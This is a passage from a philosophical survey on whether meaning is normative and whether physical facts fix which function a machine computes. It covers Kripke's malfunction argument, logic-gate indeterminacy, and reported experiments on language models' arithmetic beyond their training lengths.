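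There are also truths that nobody can believe without making them false. The sentence "It is raining and nobody believes it is", said of a small uninhabited island, could easily be true. If it is, the norm requires Jones to believe it. But to do so, she would have to believe that it is raining there, and that belief would make the sentence false.

A defender could read the norm as requiring only that Jones's beliefs match the truth. She could then comply by simply believing that it is raining on the island, which would make the awkward sentence false. But Bykvist and Hattiangadi point out that there are truths she can neither believe nor make false. One example is a fact about the distant past that is too complicated for her to understand.

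Weakening the norm doesn't help with beliefs, just as it didn't help with words. "She ought to believe it only if it is true" doesn't forbid false beliefs, for the same reason that norm 2 doesn't forbid calling cats dogs. "She may believe it if and only if it is true" permits Jones to believe the sentence about the island, but she loses that permission as soon as she believes it.

Glüer and Wikforss also argue that a norm of truth can't guide Jones in forming a belief. To follow the norm, she must first decide whether something is true, and by then she already has a belief about it. Whatever she has decided, the norm will seem to require her to believe just that. It might still be a standard for judging the resulting belief.

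David Papineau doubts that the norm binds everyone. In his part of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), he describes an elderly man who avoids evidence about his risk of cancer so that he can stay hopeful. If the man can do nothing about the risk, Papineau sees no sense in which he is acting wrongly. On Papineau's view, truth is a descriptive property, like the speed of a car. People who want a fast car ought to tune the engine, and people who value truth, for moral or personal reasons, ought to weigh the evidence. Papineau admits that the example won't persuade anyone who already believes in a special norm of belief, since they can say that the man breaks it for a good reason. But they must then explain where the norm comes from, if not from morality or from what people want.

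Even if belief has its own norm, it doesn't follow that content has one. Allan Gibbard argues that nobody ought to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white. He means an ideal "ought" that ignores practical consequences, so it holds even if an evil demon will blow up the world unless someone believes both. He thinks the meaning of "nothing" explains why. Boghossian instead explains it by a norm on belief, that one ought to believe what one has undefeated evidence for. Everyone has such evidence that the two claims can't both be true.

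Boghossian seems to be right about this. People can hope for or desire the same things they believe, and the norms for hoping and desiring, if there are any, differ from those for believing. A mathematician who supposes something impossible in order to prove it impossible has done nothing wrong, even though nobody ought to believe what she supposes.

### Norms that determine meaning and norms that follow from it

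Norms like the three for "dog" specify what Jones ought to do, given that the word means dog. Glüer and Wikforss call such norms meaning-engendered and contrast them with meaning-determining norms, which give words their meanings. Ice hockey's rule against spearing (jabbing an opponent with the stick) is part of what makes the game ice hockey, but players who break it on purpose are still playing ice hockey. A rule for the use of "green" might similarly help give the word its meaning, even for people who sometimes break the rule.

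Only meaning-determining norms could be part of what fixes content. If Jones ought to apply "dog" only to dogs because it means dog, then the norm is meaning-engendered, and it can't also be what makes the word mean dog, since nothing grounds itself. Kripke used a meaning-engendered norm to test proposed grounds of meaning. He thought that whatever makes "+" mean addition must imply that Jones should answer "125" when asked for 68 + 57. The test can rule out a proposed ground, but it can't supply one.

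Philosophers who think norms determine meaning have to say which norms do so. If a religion required its followers to apply "green" to all and only green things, that "ought" would match the word's meaning but might play no part in determining it. These philosophers also have to explain how speakers can follow a rule before their words or thoughts have any content, which threatens a regress.

Donald Davidson's theory of interpretation gives norms a different role. He held that the correct interpretation of a speaker makes her beliefs and actions largely rational and her beliefs largely true. On this view, the principle that connects facts about the speaker to her meanings may be normative even if those facts are not. Glüer and Wikforss deny that the principle is normative, arguing that it determines what counts as meaningful speech, not what anyone ought to do.

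### From "normative" to "not physical"

Even if meaning something does imply an "ought", concluding that physical facts don't fix meaning requires a further premise, that physical facts can't fix an "ought" either. *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning* defends Kripke's argument but says that neither he nor his followers had ever spelled it out in full.

In Liebesman's reconstruction of one version of the argument, if dispositions entail meanings, and meanings entail "oughts", then dispositions must entail "oughts". To show that they don't, Kripke imagined a sign "\*" that stands for no function. Someone might be disposed to give a definite answer to any question about "m \* n", but none of these answers would be right or wrong. Liebesman strengthens the example by supposing that the person produces "\*" exactly as she produces "+", but only as a tic. Dispositionalists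 can reply that having a tic isn't the same as being disposed to use a sign. Even if this reply fails, the example counts only against dispositions, and other physical facts might still determine meaning.

Hattiangadi looked for an argument that would rule out all of them, and adapted one that G. E. Moore had used about goodness in 1903. If someone defines "good" as any natural property, one can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Similarly, one could know every physical fact about Jones and still sensibly ask whether she ought to say "125". Hattiangadi does not accept that meaning is normative in this way, but wanted to find out what would follow if it were.

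Liebesman objects that the argument is no more convincing for meaning than it was for goodness. The argument also concerns concepts, and two concepts can pick out one property, as the concepts of water and H2O do. Gibbard accepts that every claim about meaning implies an "ought", but he thinks that only the concept of meaning is normative and that the property it picks out is entirely natural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, Ralph Wedgwood makes the related point that our concept of meaning could be normative even if normativity were no part of what meaning is.

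The consequences of normativity also depend on what "fix" means. If meaning is normative, it might well be irreducible to physical facts. But many philosophers who think that goodness can't be reduced to natural facts still hold that it supervenes on them. Moore, for example, thought that two things exactly alike in their nature must be equally good. If "oughts" supervene on physical facts in this way, two physically identical worlds can't differ in what anyone ought to say, and normativity gives no reason to think they could differ in what anyone means.

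It is harder to judge whether physical facts can ground an "ought". An act may be wrong because it causes needless pain, even if being wrong isn't the same as causing pain. Likewise, Jones's physical state and surroundings might make it true that she ought to say "125". Boghossian thinks that Kripke's point counts at most against an a priori reduction and leaves open whether natural facts ultimately ground meaning. But some philosophers would say that pain makes an act wrong only together with a moral principle, and that the principle isn't a physical fact. If they are right, physical facts can only partly ground an "ought". This would support the conclusion that physical facts alone don't fix content, but the argument relies on a general theory of norms that has little to do with words or machines.

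In *Rule-Following and the Irreducibility of Intentional States* (2008), Heikinheimo argues for the stronger conclusion that nobody could define a belief by its causal role. His target is Jaegwon Kim's account of reduction, which begins with such a definition. A gene, for example, is defined as whatever encodes and transmits genetic information, and biologists then found that DNA does this. A similar definition of a belief, he claims, would count a cow that someone mistakenly calls a horse among the things she means by "horse".

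This is the objection from error again, and it would be just as serious if meaning implied no "ought". To meet it, a theory must determine which uses are mistakes, and a standard that only separates true from false would be enough for that. Heikinheimo also grants that his argument doesn't rule out theories on which content depends on a state's history, because they aren't attempts to define content by the state's present causal role. He suspects that they fail too, since he doubts that facts about the brain could explain why beliefs can fit or fail to fit the world, but he says his remarks on this aren't conclusive.

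Boghossian thinks the harder problem is justification. When Jones sees a green leaf and says "green", what she means by the word gives her a reason to choose it, and she is aware of that reason. A disposition to say "green" wouldn't give her such a reason. The fact that she would say it in ideal conditions wouldn't either, because she doesn't know what those conditions are. But this doesn't show that meaning is normative, since perception justifies beliefs and isn't itself normative. Boghossian adds that no other theory of meaning explains this justification well either, except in special cases such as words with explicit definitions, so the problem doesn't favour non-physical theories over physical ones.

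### Whether an LLM could be subject to such an ought

Suppose a chatbot outputs "68 + 57 = 126". If the sentence has its ordinary meaning, which can come from users, it is false. Whether the chatbot has also done something it ought not to have done depends on what it takes for a norm to apply to something.

On one view, a norm of language applies only to speakers who follow it or at least accept it, so an LLM would need attitudes of its own to be subject to one. On another view, such norms are like laws, which apply even to citizens who have never accepted them, so an LLM could be subject to them without accepting anything. But laws apply to citizens and not to their calculators, apparently because only the citizens can act for reasons. So if norms of language are like laws, whether they apply to an LLM seems to depend on whether it is an agent.

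Benjamin Jarvis suggests that some norms apply to representations and not to agents. A map ought to represent the land accurately because someone designed it to, although the map has no control over whether it does. Likewise, training might create an "ought" for an LLM's internal states by shaping what they do. Papineau rejects this kind of inference even for living things. Natural selection may have designed human knuckles for hitting people, he says, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to hit people. And if training did create an "ought", it might be the wrong one. A model trained only to predict text full of the misprint "68 + 57 = 126" would be doing what training shaped it to do when it output "126". An "ought" that came from training for success at arithmetic would fit the truth better.

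Hannah Ginsborg has proposed a more basic kind of norm, partly to distinguish people who understand their words from parrots and automatons. On her account, a word has meaning for a speaker if she is disposed to use it in a certain way and also disposed to regard those uses as appropriate. She doesn't need to know any rule or already know what the word means. A chatbot can output "That was a mistake" and then a different sum, which looks a little like regarding the earlier answer as inappropriate, but it may only be producing more text. Alexander Miller doubts that anyone can regard a use as appropriate without already taking the word to have a meaning or a standard of correctness. He raised this objection against Ginsborg's account, and it applies to the chatbot as well.

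An LLM might have representations with content even if it weren't subject to any of these norms. Papineau argues that young children and higher mammals have beliefs although they show no sign of observing norms of judgement, and it seems far-fetched to deny them beliefs for that reason. If an infant believes that a toy is under the blanket and it isn't, her belief is false, even though she hasn't failed to do anything she ought to have done.

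## Which function a physical machine computes

Even complete measurements of a circuit that works perfectly may leave open which function it computes. Machines may look like easier cases than Jones because engineers can measure every voltage in a simple circuit and predict what it will do with any input, which nobody can do with a brain.

### A gate that computes AND or OR

A logic gate takes in one or more voltages and puts out another. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two inputs and one output, similar to an example the engineer Ralph Slutz gave in about 1950. Every voltage in it is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). To treat the gate as doing logic, someone has to decide which voltage stands for 1 (true) and which for 0 (false).

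| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high voltage counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high voltage counts as 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. The voltages are the same either way, and Fresco and colleagues conclude that there is no fact about which function the gate computes. Copeland and Shagrir (2026) call this computational indeterminacy in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*.

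Relabelling a gate's voltages can't make it compute just any function. The labels don't change which voltages come out, and Fresco and colleagues treat a table of those voltages as a scientific hypothesis that measurements can refute. They also require each voltage to have the same label at the inputs and the output. Some gates then compute the same function whichever voltage counts as 1. One example is a NOT gate, which turns low into high and high into low.

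Swapping the labels can also change which arithmetic function a circuit computes. A common kind of adding circuit takes two eight-digit binary numbers and works through them column by column. Suppose the wire that feeds a carry into the first column is always at low voltage. If high voltage stands for 1, the circuit adds, so it gives 385 for 187 and 198. If high voltage stands for 0, the same voltages stand for 68, 57 and 126. The circuit then always gives one more than the sum, even though it has no fault, because the low voltage on the carry wire now stands for a carry of 1.

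Joe Dewhurst avoids the ambiguity by distinguishing computations by physical properties such as specific voltages. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and one that runs on water pressure would then compute different functions. So would two electrical AND gates if one ran at 0 to 10 volts and the other at 50 to 100. This is a serious drawback, since people talk about computation largely to describe what different kinds of hardware have in common.

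In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Oron Shagrir holds instead that the content of a system's states helps to determine which function it computes. One of his examples, which Frances Egan describes in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, is a system that moves an arm if at least one of two sensors is stimulated. The gate in the table could do this job if stimulated sensors sent it low voltages and a low output moved the arm. It would then be natural to say that the gate computes OR, but it can also be described as computing AND, because the arm stays still if and only if both sensors are at rest. Preferring OR requires taking low voltages to represent the presence of stimulation, rather than taking high voltages to represent its absence.

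If Shagrir is right that the function a circuit computes depends on content, a physical theory of content can't start from that function. Egan disagrees because she regards content as a gloss on the computation.

Neuroscientists meet the same problem when they say that a group of neurons computes some function. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that scientists can rationally choose between the candidate functions using the same methods they use to choose between physical hypotheses. For instance, they might look at what the neighbouring neurons do. But even if OR were the better description of a neuron because it made the animal's behaviour easier to explain, it wouldn't follow that AND was false of that neuron.

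Which function the gate computes is an easier question than Kripke's in one respect. Once people agree that a high voltage stands for 1, they agree that the gate computes AND. Kripke's question about machines arises even after everyone agrees what the inputs and outputs stand for.

### Kripke on malfunction

Kripke posed the question in "Lessons on Functionalism and Automata", an unpublished address at the Wittgenstein Symposium in Kirchberg am Wechsel, Austria. The Saul Kripke Center's *Archive* dates the address to 23 August 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from a transcript and notes that Kripke was speaking for himself here, unlike in his book on Wittgenstein.

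His target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. Hilary Putnam's version from the 1960s compared mental states to steps in a computer program. One adding machine carries a 1 by turning a gear, and another by sending an electric pulse. Carrying a 1 is therefore not the same thing as turning a gear, but it involves nothing non-physical. Putnam suggested that mental states relate to the brain as program steps relate to hardware.

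Suppose someone multiplies 13 by 14 in her head and answers "182". On Putnam's view, her brain runs a subprogram for multiplication, and Kripke asked what makes it one for multiplication. The brain's limited storage is a problem for the obvious answer, that the subprogram gives the product of any two numbers. Because of that limit, the brain seems best compared to a finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine can add numbers of any length if it receives them digit by digit from the right, because it only has to store whether it is carrying a 1. Multiplying longer numbers requires it to store more, so it can't multiply numbers of every length.

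Functionalists can turn to Turing machines, which have unlimited storage. But Kripke pointed out that a Turing machine is an abstract program, which a physical machine carries out imperfectly. Every physical machine sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down, so none of them gives the product for every pair of numbers. A machine's outputs will also fit functions other than multiplication. Burgess calls one of these "nultiplication" and defines it using a number N, a power of 10 larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe.

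- m nultiplied by n = m × n, if m and n are both less than N
- m nultiplied by n = 0, otherwise

No machine will ever receive an input on which the two functions differ.

Physical facts alone can't establish that a machine multiplies on the grounds that it would give the product if it never malfunctioned, because they don't determine what counts as a malfunction. Burgess regards this point of Kripke's as the most important in the lecture. To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics has not explained things by what they are supposed to do since people stopped saying that heavy objects fall because they are trying to reach their proper place. A physicist can determine whether the machine is malfunctioning if it is a multiplier or if it is a nultiplier, and both results may well be physical facts. But they don't settle whether it is actually malfunctioning until someone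 settles which of the two it is.

Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes this problem as circular. Engineers can't tell which function a machine computes without idealising its behaviour, which means setting aside its breakdowns. But they can't tell which events are breakdowns until they know which function it computes, because what looks like a breakdown might be normal operation for a machine that computes a different function.

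This version of the circle concerns what engineers can know, and a functionalist might answer that the machine computes one function or the other even if no one can tell which. Burgess's version is harder to answer this way because the engineers in it aren't missing any physical fact. They could know everything about how the machine behaves relative to each program and still have to choose a program.

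### Why designers' intentions seem to settle the matter

People who use computers rarely notice this problem. Burgess's explanation is that somebody designed the machine to carry out a particular program, so it isn't an object that, in Kripke's phrase, "just fell from the sky". If a pocket calculator shows "E" when a product is too long for its display, the physical facts don't show whether "E" is the value of some odd function or an error message. The designers know, and they can explain it in the manual.

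Whether a machine is faulty can depend on what its designers intended, even when nothing in it is broken. Suppose a chip's designers leave one wrong number in a look-up table, so every copy gives the same wrong product for one pair of inputs. The circuits in each copy are working as built, but the output is still a mistake because the designers wanted the chip to multiply.

This answer takes the content of the designers' intentions for granted, and even then it doesn't cover every machine. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) extends the argument from minds to physical computers. He asks which user of a computer gets to stipulate what it computes, and leaves the question open. Someone might buy the chip with the wrong number in it because she wants that number. LLMs raise a further difficulty because training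 sets their parameters, so usually no engineer intended a given group of artificial neurons to compute anything in particular.

Human brains have no human designers. Burgess adds that even if a god designed them, we would have to know what the god intended. He also denies that evolution can take the designer's place. He thinks Darwinians can say that the heart pumps blood but not that this is what it is for, since natural selection has no purposes. Many philosophers of biology would disagree, and theories that ground content in selection depend on those philosophers being right. If Burgess is right, though, the brain is like a machine that fell from the sky. One can regard it as running many different programs, and no physical fact determines which one it is supposed to run.

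### Two questions that Burgess leaves open

Burgess accepts much of this but can't see how it counts against every kind of functionalism. David Lewis defined pain as the state that typically has certain causes, such as a cut, and certain effects, such as a wish to be rid of it. This definition doesn't mention an abstract program, so it is unclear why it should matter that physical machines carry out programs imperfectly. The word "typically" might just mean "usually", so it doesn't obviously bring back the idea of what a thing is supposed to do.

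Kripke's own examples, belief and meaning, may offer an answer. The causal role of meaning multiplication by "times" would presumably include answering questions about "times" with products. But any state that plays this role within a person's limits also fits the role of meaning nultiplication, a function that matches multiplication within those limits and differs beyond them. This is the objection from finitude again, and the comparison with machines adds nothing to it.

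Burgess also asks what Kripke would say to Lewis's appeal to natural functions. Against a similar appeal to simplicity, Kripke had objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Burgess sees that this objection doesn't apply to Lewis, whose natural divisions are features of the world, not of human judgement. He compares them to the planes along which a crystal splits. A diamond-cutter's tap is weak and imprecise, yet the crystal splits along a plane that extends far beyond the point struck. In the same way, a person's few answers might pick out an infinite function. Burgess says he can respond only with an incredulous stare, and he hoped that Kripke had a better reply.

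### Stabler's wire

Edward Stabler, a computer scientist who had heard one of Kripke's talks, gave an early reply in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987). He argued that a small, natural addition to the standard account of computing would meet Kripke's criticism without circularity. His example is a very simple computer, a wire that carries voltage pulses from one end to the other, so three pulses in produce three pulses out. If n pulses stand for the number n, the wire computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it is given.

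Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, quotes Stabler's definition. In outline, a physical system computes a function if and only if:

1. There is a scheme that maps its physical inputs to the numbers the function applies to, and another that maps its physical outputs to the function's values.
2. Physical laws guarantee that, in certain circumstances, and if the system satisfied conditions of normal operation for long enough, each input would lead to an output that stands for the right value.

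The phrase "for long enough" is there to deal with the machine's finite life, and "normal operation" is there to deal with its errors.

Ramos-Díaz supposes that the wire can carry at most ten pulses and that nothing comes out if more than ten go in. He then defines a rival to identity, which he calls quidentity:

- the quidentity of n = n, if n ≤ 10
- the quidentity of n = 0, otherwise

Ramos-Díaz sets the cutoff at n < 10, but the wire passes on ten pulses, so the value for 10 must be 10. The wire can be described either as an identity device that fails after ten pulses or as a quidentity device that works correctly. The choice of 10 doesn't matter, since every physical device has some limit.

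The wire's behaviour fits quidentity better than identity. If n pulses stand for n, then no pulses stand for 0, which is the quidentity of 11. So the wire gives the right value of quidentity for every number, but of identity only up to ten. Stabler could say that silence after eleven pulses is the lack of an answer rather than the answer 0, but then silence couldn't be the wire's answer to 0 either, and he would have to start the numbers at 1.

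In his second clause he gives a better reply, that the wire needs only a sturdier conductor to carry eleven pulses, and with one it would go on doing what it has always done. Ramos-Díaz, following Buechner, calls this circular. If the wire is a quidentity device, then it operates normally when it stops after ten pulses, and a wire that let through eleven would be defective. Calling the sturdier wire the normal one therefore assumes that the wire is supposed to compute identity.

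Stabler can avoid the circle by listing his conditions in physical terms, such as a maximum temperature and a minimum thickness of copper, without mentioning identity. But another purely physical list describes the wire as it is, and under those conditions the wire computes quidentity. Stabler needs a physical reason to call the first list "normal". As Ramos-Díaz says in a note, "normal" can mean that something behaves as physical laws lead one to expect, or that it applies a rule correctly, and a wire that stops at ten is normal in the first sense.

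Looking for that reason inside the device can provide good evidence of what a designer wanted, but it doesn't show that overheating is a failure if there was no designer. The wire may stop because it overheats, or because a counter opens a switch after the tenth pulse. An engineer who found the counter would conclude that somebody wanted the device to stop there. But overheating can also be part of how a device is meant to work, as in a fuse, which is meant to overheat when too much current passes through it.

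### Ramos-Díaz's argument

Ramos-Díaz builds the example into a general argument against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Two rules are incompatible, in the sense he needs, if they require different outputs for some input. His premises are:

1. Physical mechanisms carry out mathematical rules.
2. If a mechanism carries out a rule, it does so solely in virtue of its physical properties.
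3. Nothing can carry out incompatible rules at the same time and in the same respect.
4. Physical properties alone cannot exclude incompatible rules from being carried out at the same time and in the same respect.

He assumes premise 1 for the sake of argument, and he thinks physicalism requires premise 2. From premises 2 and 4, he infers that a mechanism that carries out one rule also carries out others incompatible with it. This contradicts premise 3, so he concludes that no mechanism carries out a mathematical rule solely in virtue of its physical properties.

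Premises 2 and 4 don't show that the wire computes both identity and quidentity. Jones's height is compatible with her being left-handed and with her being right-handed, but it doesn't follow that she is both. Likewise, even if the physical facts about the wire are compatible with its computing either function, it may not compute both.

Ramos-Díaz doesn't need this step, however. If the wire's physical properties were enough to make it compute identity, and nothing can compute both functions, then those properties would exclude quidentity. According to premise 4, they can't. So the four premises are inconsistent even without the claim that the wire computes both, and the argument depends on premise 4. The wire supports this premise only if its physical properties favour neither function. Someone who agrees with Lewis that identity is more natural, or with Stabler that some conditions are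 normal for physical reasons, will reject premise 4. The earlier dispute with Stabler was therefore about whether this premise is true, so the argument can't settle it.

Premise 3 depends on the words "in the same respect". The gate computes AND on one labelling and OR on the other, and nobody finds this contradictory. The wire might similarly compute identity relative to one list of conditions and quidentity relative to another. Ramos-Díaz objects that a device computing both would make contradictory counterfactuals true. If it is computing identity, the correct output for eleven pulses would be eleven, and if it is computing quidentity, the correct output would be none. But these statements have different antecedents, so they conflict only if there is a single correct output that doesn't depend on which function one has in mind. A physicalist who relativises the function will deny that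 there is. She then gives up the claim that one of the two is the wire's real function, which is a serious concession if she hoped to use that function to explain what the wire's pulses mean.

She could also say that the wire computes a finite function, not either of the infinite ones. This function takes each number from 0 to 10 to itself and is undefined for anything larger. It doesn't conflict with identity or quidentity, because it has no value where they disagree. Ramos-Díaz says his argument only needs functions that go beyond what any device could reach in the lifetime of the universe, not strictly infinite ones. But this doesn't exclude the finite proposal, because the proposed function covers only what the device can do.

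The proposal also still needs someone to fix what the pulses stand for. It accounts for a machine's limits but not its errors, because a machine whose worn wire occasionally dropped a pulse would have made no mistake, just as Smith makes none on the basic dispositional theory. And if no machine computes an infinite function, a physicalist would have to explain how Jones, who is also finite, can mean one by "+". She might answer that he doesn't, although mathematicians talk as if people do mean infinite functions.

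Ramos-Díaz says that the wire on its own implements neither identity nor quidentity. He allows that a designer's intentions or users' practices can determine which one it implements. He rejects this answer for people because he considers it evident that they do follow definite mathematical rules, and he concludes that human thought is not wholly physical.

### Supervenience and Twin Earth

Some physicalists would settle for saying that the wire's function supervenes on the physical facts, meaning that the function can't change without a physical change. Ramos-Díaz answers with a story set on Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where people use quidentity as ordinary people use identity. Someone takes the wire there without changing it. Everybody on Earth called it a limited identity device, but everybody on Twin Earth calls it an excellent quidentity device. He thinks nothing in the wire makes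 either group wrong. He says that physicalists who reply by appealing to supervenience are assuming what is in dispute.

But the story describes a change in what people say about the wire, and supervenience would fail only if the wire's function changed. If neither group is right, the wire has no function of this kind on either planet, so no function has changed. If each group is right about the wire in its own surroundings, the function has changed, but so have the surroundings, which include different people with different habits and manuals. This is no problem for a physicalist who counts those surroundings among the physical facts. Ramos-Díaz says that his argument also applies to these wider facts, as long as they are all physical. It may, but showing this would require a case in which the users are physically identical too, and in Twin Earth they aren't.

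The argument is a stronger objection to the claim that physical facts ground the function, because those facts would then have to explain why the wire computes identity and not quidentity.

### Whether a rock runs every program

A more extreme claim is that any object implements nearly any program. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, traces it to Putnam's simple account of implementation. On this account, a physical system implements a computation if some mapping from its physical states to the computation's states preserves their order. Putnam offered a proof that, under this definition, every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. John Searle claimed that one could interpret the molecules in his wall as running WordStar, a word processor.

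For example, suppose a program alternates between two states, A, B, A, B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different temperatures. If we label the first and third temperatures A and the second and fourth B, the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. With enough temperatures, we could map the rock to a much longer program in the same way.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's proof fails because implementation requires more than this. According to Schweizer, Chalmers requires causal regularities that link each physical state to the next. The rock doesn't meet this requirement, because A and B play no part in how its first temperature leads to its second, and nothing guarantees that it would have gone to B from another state labelled A. A calculator does meet it, since pressing different keys would have led to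 different results. Chalmers therefore holds that saying a system implements a given automaton places "a very strong constraint" on it.

Schweizer thinks a causal requirement excludes too much. When someone works through a Turing machine's program with pencil and paper, he argues, each line written is a step in the computation, but no line causes the next. He also imagines a person who tosses a coin before each step and follows the rule only if it lands heads. If it lands heads every time, Schweizer says, the person has carried out the program, although no causal regularity guaranteed it. Chalmers could naturally reply to the first example that the system includes the person as well as the paper, and that the person's reading of one line helps cause the next. The second example is less clear, because one could equally say that the coin-tosser produced the right steps without running the program,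 as a student can write down a correct proof by luck.

Even if Chalmers is right about the rock, the gate and the wire remain ambiguous. The gate's causes and effects are the same whether high counts as 1 or 0. Causal facts may fix which finite automaton describes the wire, including its silence after ten pulses, but they don't determine whether that silence is a fault. Schweizer therefore relies only on the claim that no interpretation of a physical system is uniquely correct, which is weaker than the claim that everything runs every program. He compares being a computer to being a table, which depends on human practices as well as on the wood. Ramos-Díaz grants for the sake of argument that the stronger claim is false, since he needs only one pair of incompatible rules.

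The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) observes that ordinary people distinguish calculators from rocks without any of this theory, and asks what the difference is. Gualtiero Piccinini answers that a computer is a mechanism whose function is to compute. It manipulates what he calls medium-independent vehicles, which *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* explains as physical variables defined only by their degrees of freedom, such as being in one of two states, whatever they are made of. A stomach isn't a computer on this account, because digestion depends on the chemistry of the food. Unlike Dewhurst's account, Piccinini's can count a voltage and a water pressure as equivalent.

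Piccinini's use of "function" also lets him talk about malfunction. If the purpose of a mechanism is to pass on every pulse it receives, then a wire that drops one has malfunctioned, however often this happens. Kripke would ask where the purpose comes from. For a calculator it can come from the designers, but for a brain Piccinini needs a biological source, such as what the mechanism contributes to survival. Biology might explain why a neuron that stops firing when starved of oxygen has failed. It is much less likely to distinguish multiplication from nultiplication, since no animal's survival has ever depended on the product of numbers larger than N.

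*Computational Implementation* (2016) suggests giving up the search for such an analysis. It treats the relation between a physical system and the computation it realises as a primitive concept, on the grounds that most philosophically interesting concepts resist non-circular definition. This is reasonable advice for scientists, who can use a concept well without being able to define it. A physicalist can accept it too, since a concept that nobody can define may still pick out something physical. But she still has to explain which physical facts make it true that the wire computes identity, and treating the concept as primitive doesn't explain this.

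## What experiments on neural networks show about the rules they follow

Stabler's wire is easy to predict, but nobody knows in advance what a trained network will output for a new sum or which of its parts will produce the answer. Researchers can find out by giving the network longer numbers than those in its training data, or by changing its activations and seeing how its output changes. These experiments can show what a network does and whether anything inside it corresponds to the difference between adding and quadding, but no single result will refute Kripke's sceptic, who already grants every physical fact.

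### Sums longer than those in training

Barman and colleagues further trained six existing language models on addition, using numbers up to a set length, and then tested them on longer numbers. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30% | 0% | 0% |
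| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 95% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 99% | 14% | 2% |

The zeros for GPT-2 and OPT mean little, since these models had hardly learned the shorter sums. The other falls are striking. The researchers tried six remedies:

- Replace each number in the text with a single vector for its value, and produce the answer with a separate digit decoder. The three smallest models then scored 58–59% on numbers one or two digits longer, but under 2% beyond that.
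- Keep the text, add numerical information to it, and train the model to encode such things as carries. Qwen3-0.6B reached 73% and then 10%.
- Mark each digit with its column. Qwen3-0.6B reached 73% and then 34%, the best result at that distance.
- State the rule in the prompt.
- Train the model to write out its intermediate steps.
- Change the formula by which the network weighs earlier tokens.

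They tested the last three on a different task, deciding whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. None of the six prevented the fall, though several delayed it.

The second remedy also made the last digit of the sum easier to recover from Llama-3.2-1B's internal state just before it answered. A simple linear readout found the digit 85% of the time, compared with 13% after ordinary training (guessing would give 10%). The model's accuracy on longer numbers still collapsed. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't separate trouble representing long numerals from trouble adding them.

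They also tested ten models as released: Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-32B, and SmolLM2 with 135 and 360 million. They used 214 pairs of word problems based on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then apply its own formula to a problem about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks.

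Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B each solved about 90% of the second problems directly, but 87% and 72% using formulas they had written. When the largest number had 13 digits, the scores with formulas fell to 44% and 30%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59% to 2%. Few of these errors came from wrong formulas. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas, and from these it got 181 right answers with the original numbers but only 90 with the huge ones. Most people would also fail to multiply 13-digit numbers in their heads, and we wouldn't conclude that they had misunderstood the formula.

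The failures in another test are harder to excuse, because the prompt spelled out a procedure for adding column by column and asked for every intermediate state. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B gave 90 correct sums out of 100, but only 24 came with a correct record of the steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it correctly answered "96,460", although the last line of its working would have led to 100,000. The procedure that the model appeared to be writing out therefore did not produce its answer.

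Barman and colleagues think that a model with the rule for addition should get gradually worse as numbers grow, and that the plus/quus problem predicts a sudden collapse. But a pocket calculator also fails suddenly when a number is too long for its display. And Kripke's argument doesn't predict failure, so it would apply equally to a network that never made a mistake. They have a stronger case when they warn test designers that a high score on a finite set of problems doesn't show which rule a model would apply to problems outside that set.

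### Larger models on long sums

Findings about small models can't be assumed to hold for all networks. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues gave models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most of the models made errors by 20 digits. More reasoning improves accuracy considerably, however. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 scored 98.4% on addition with the most reasoning and 76.6% with the least.

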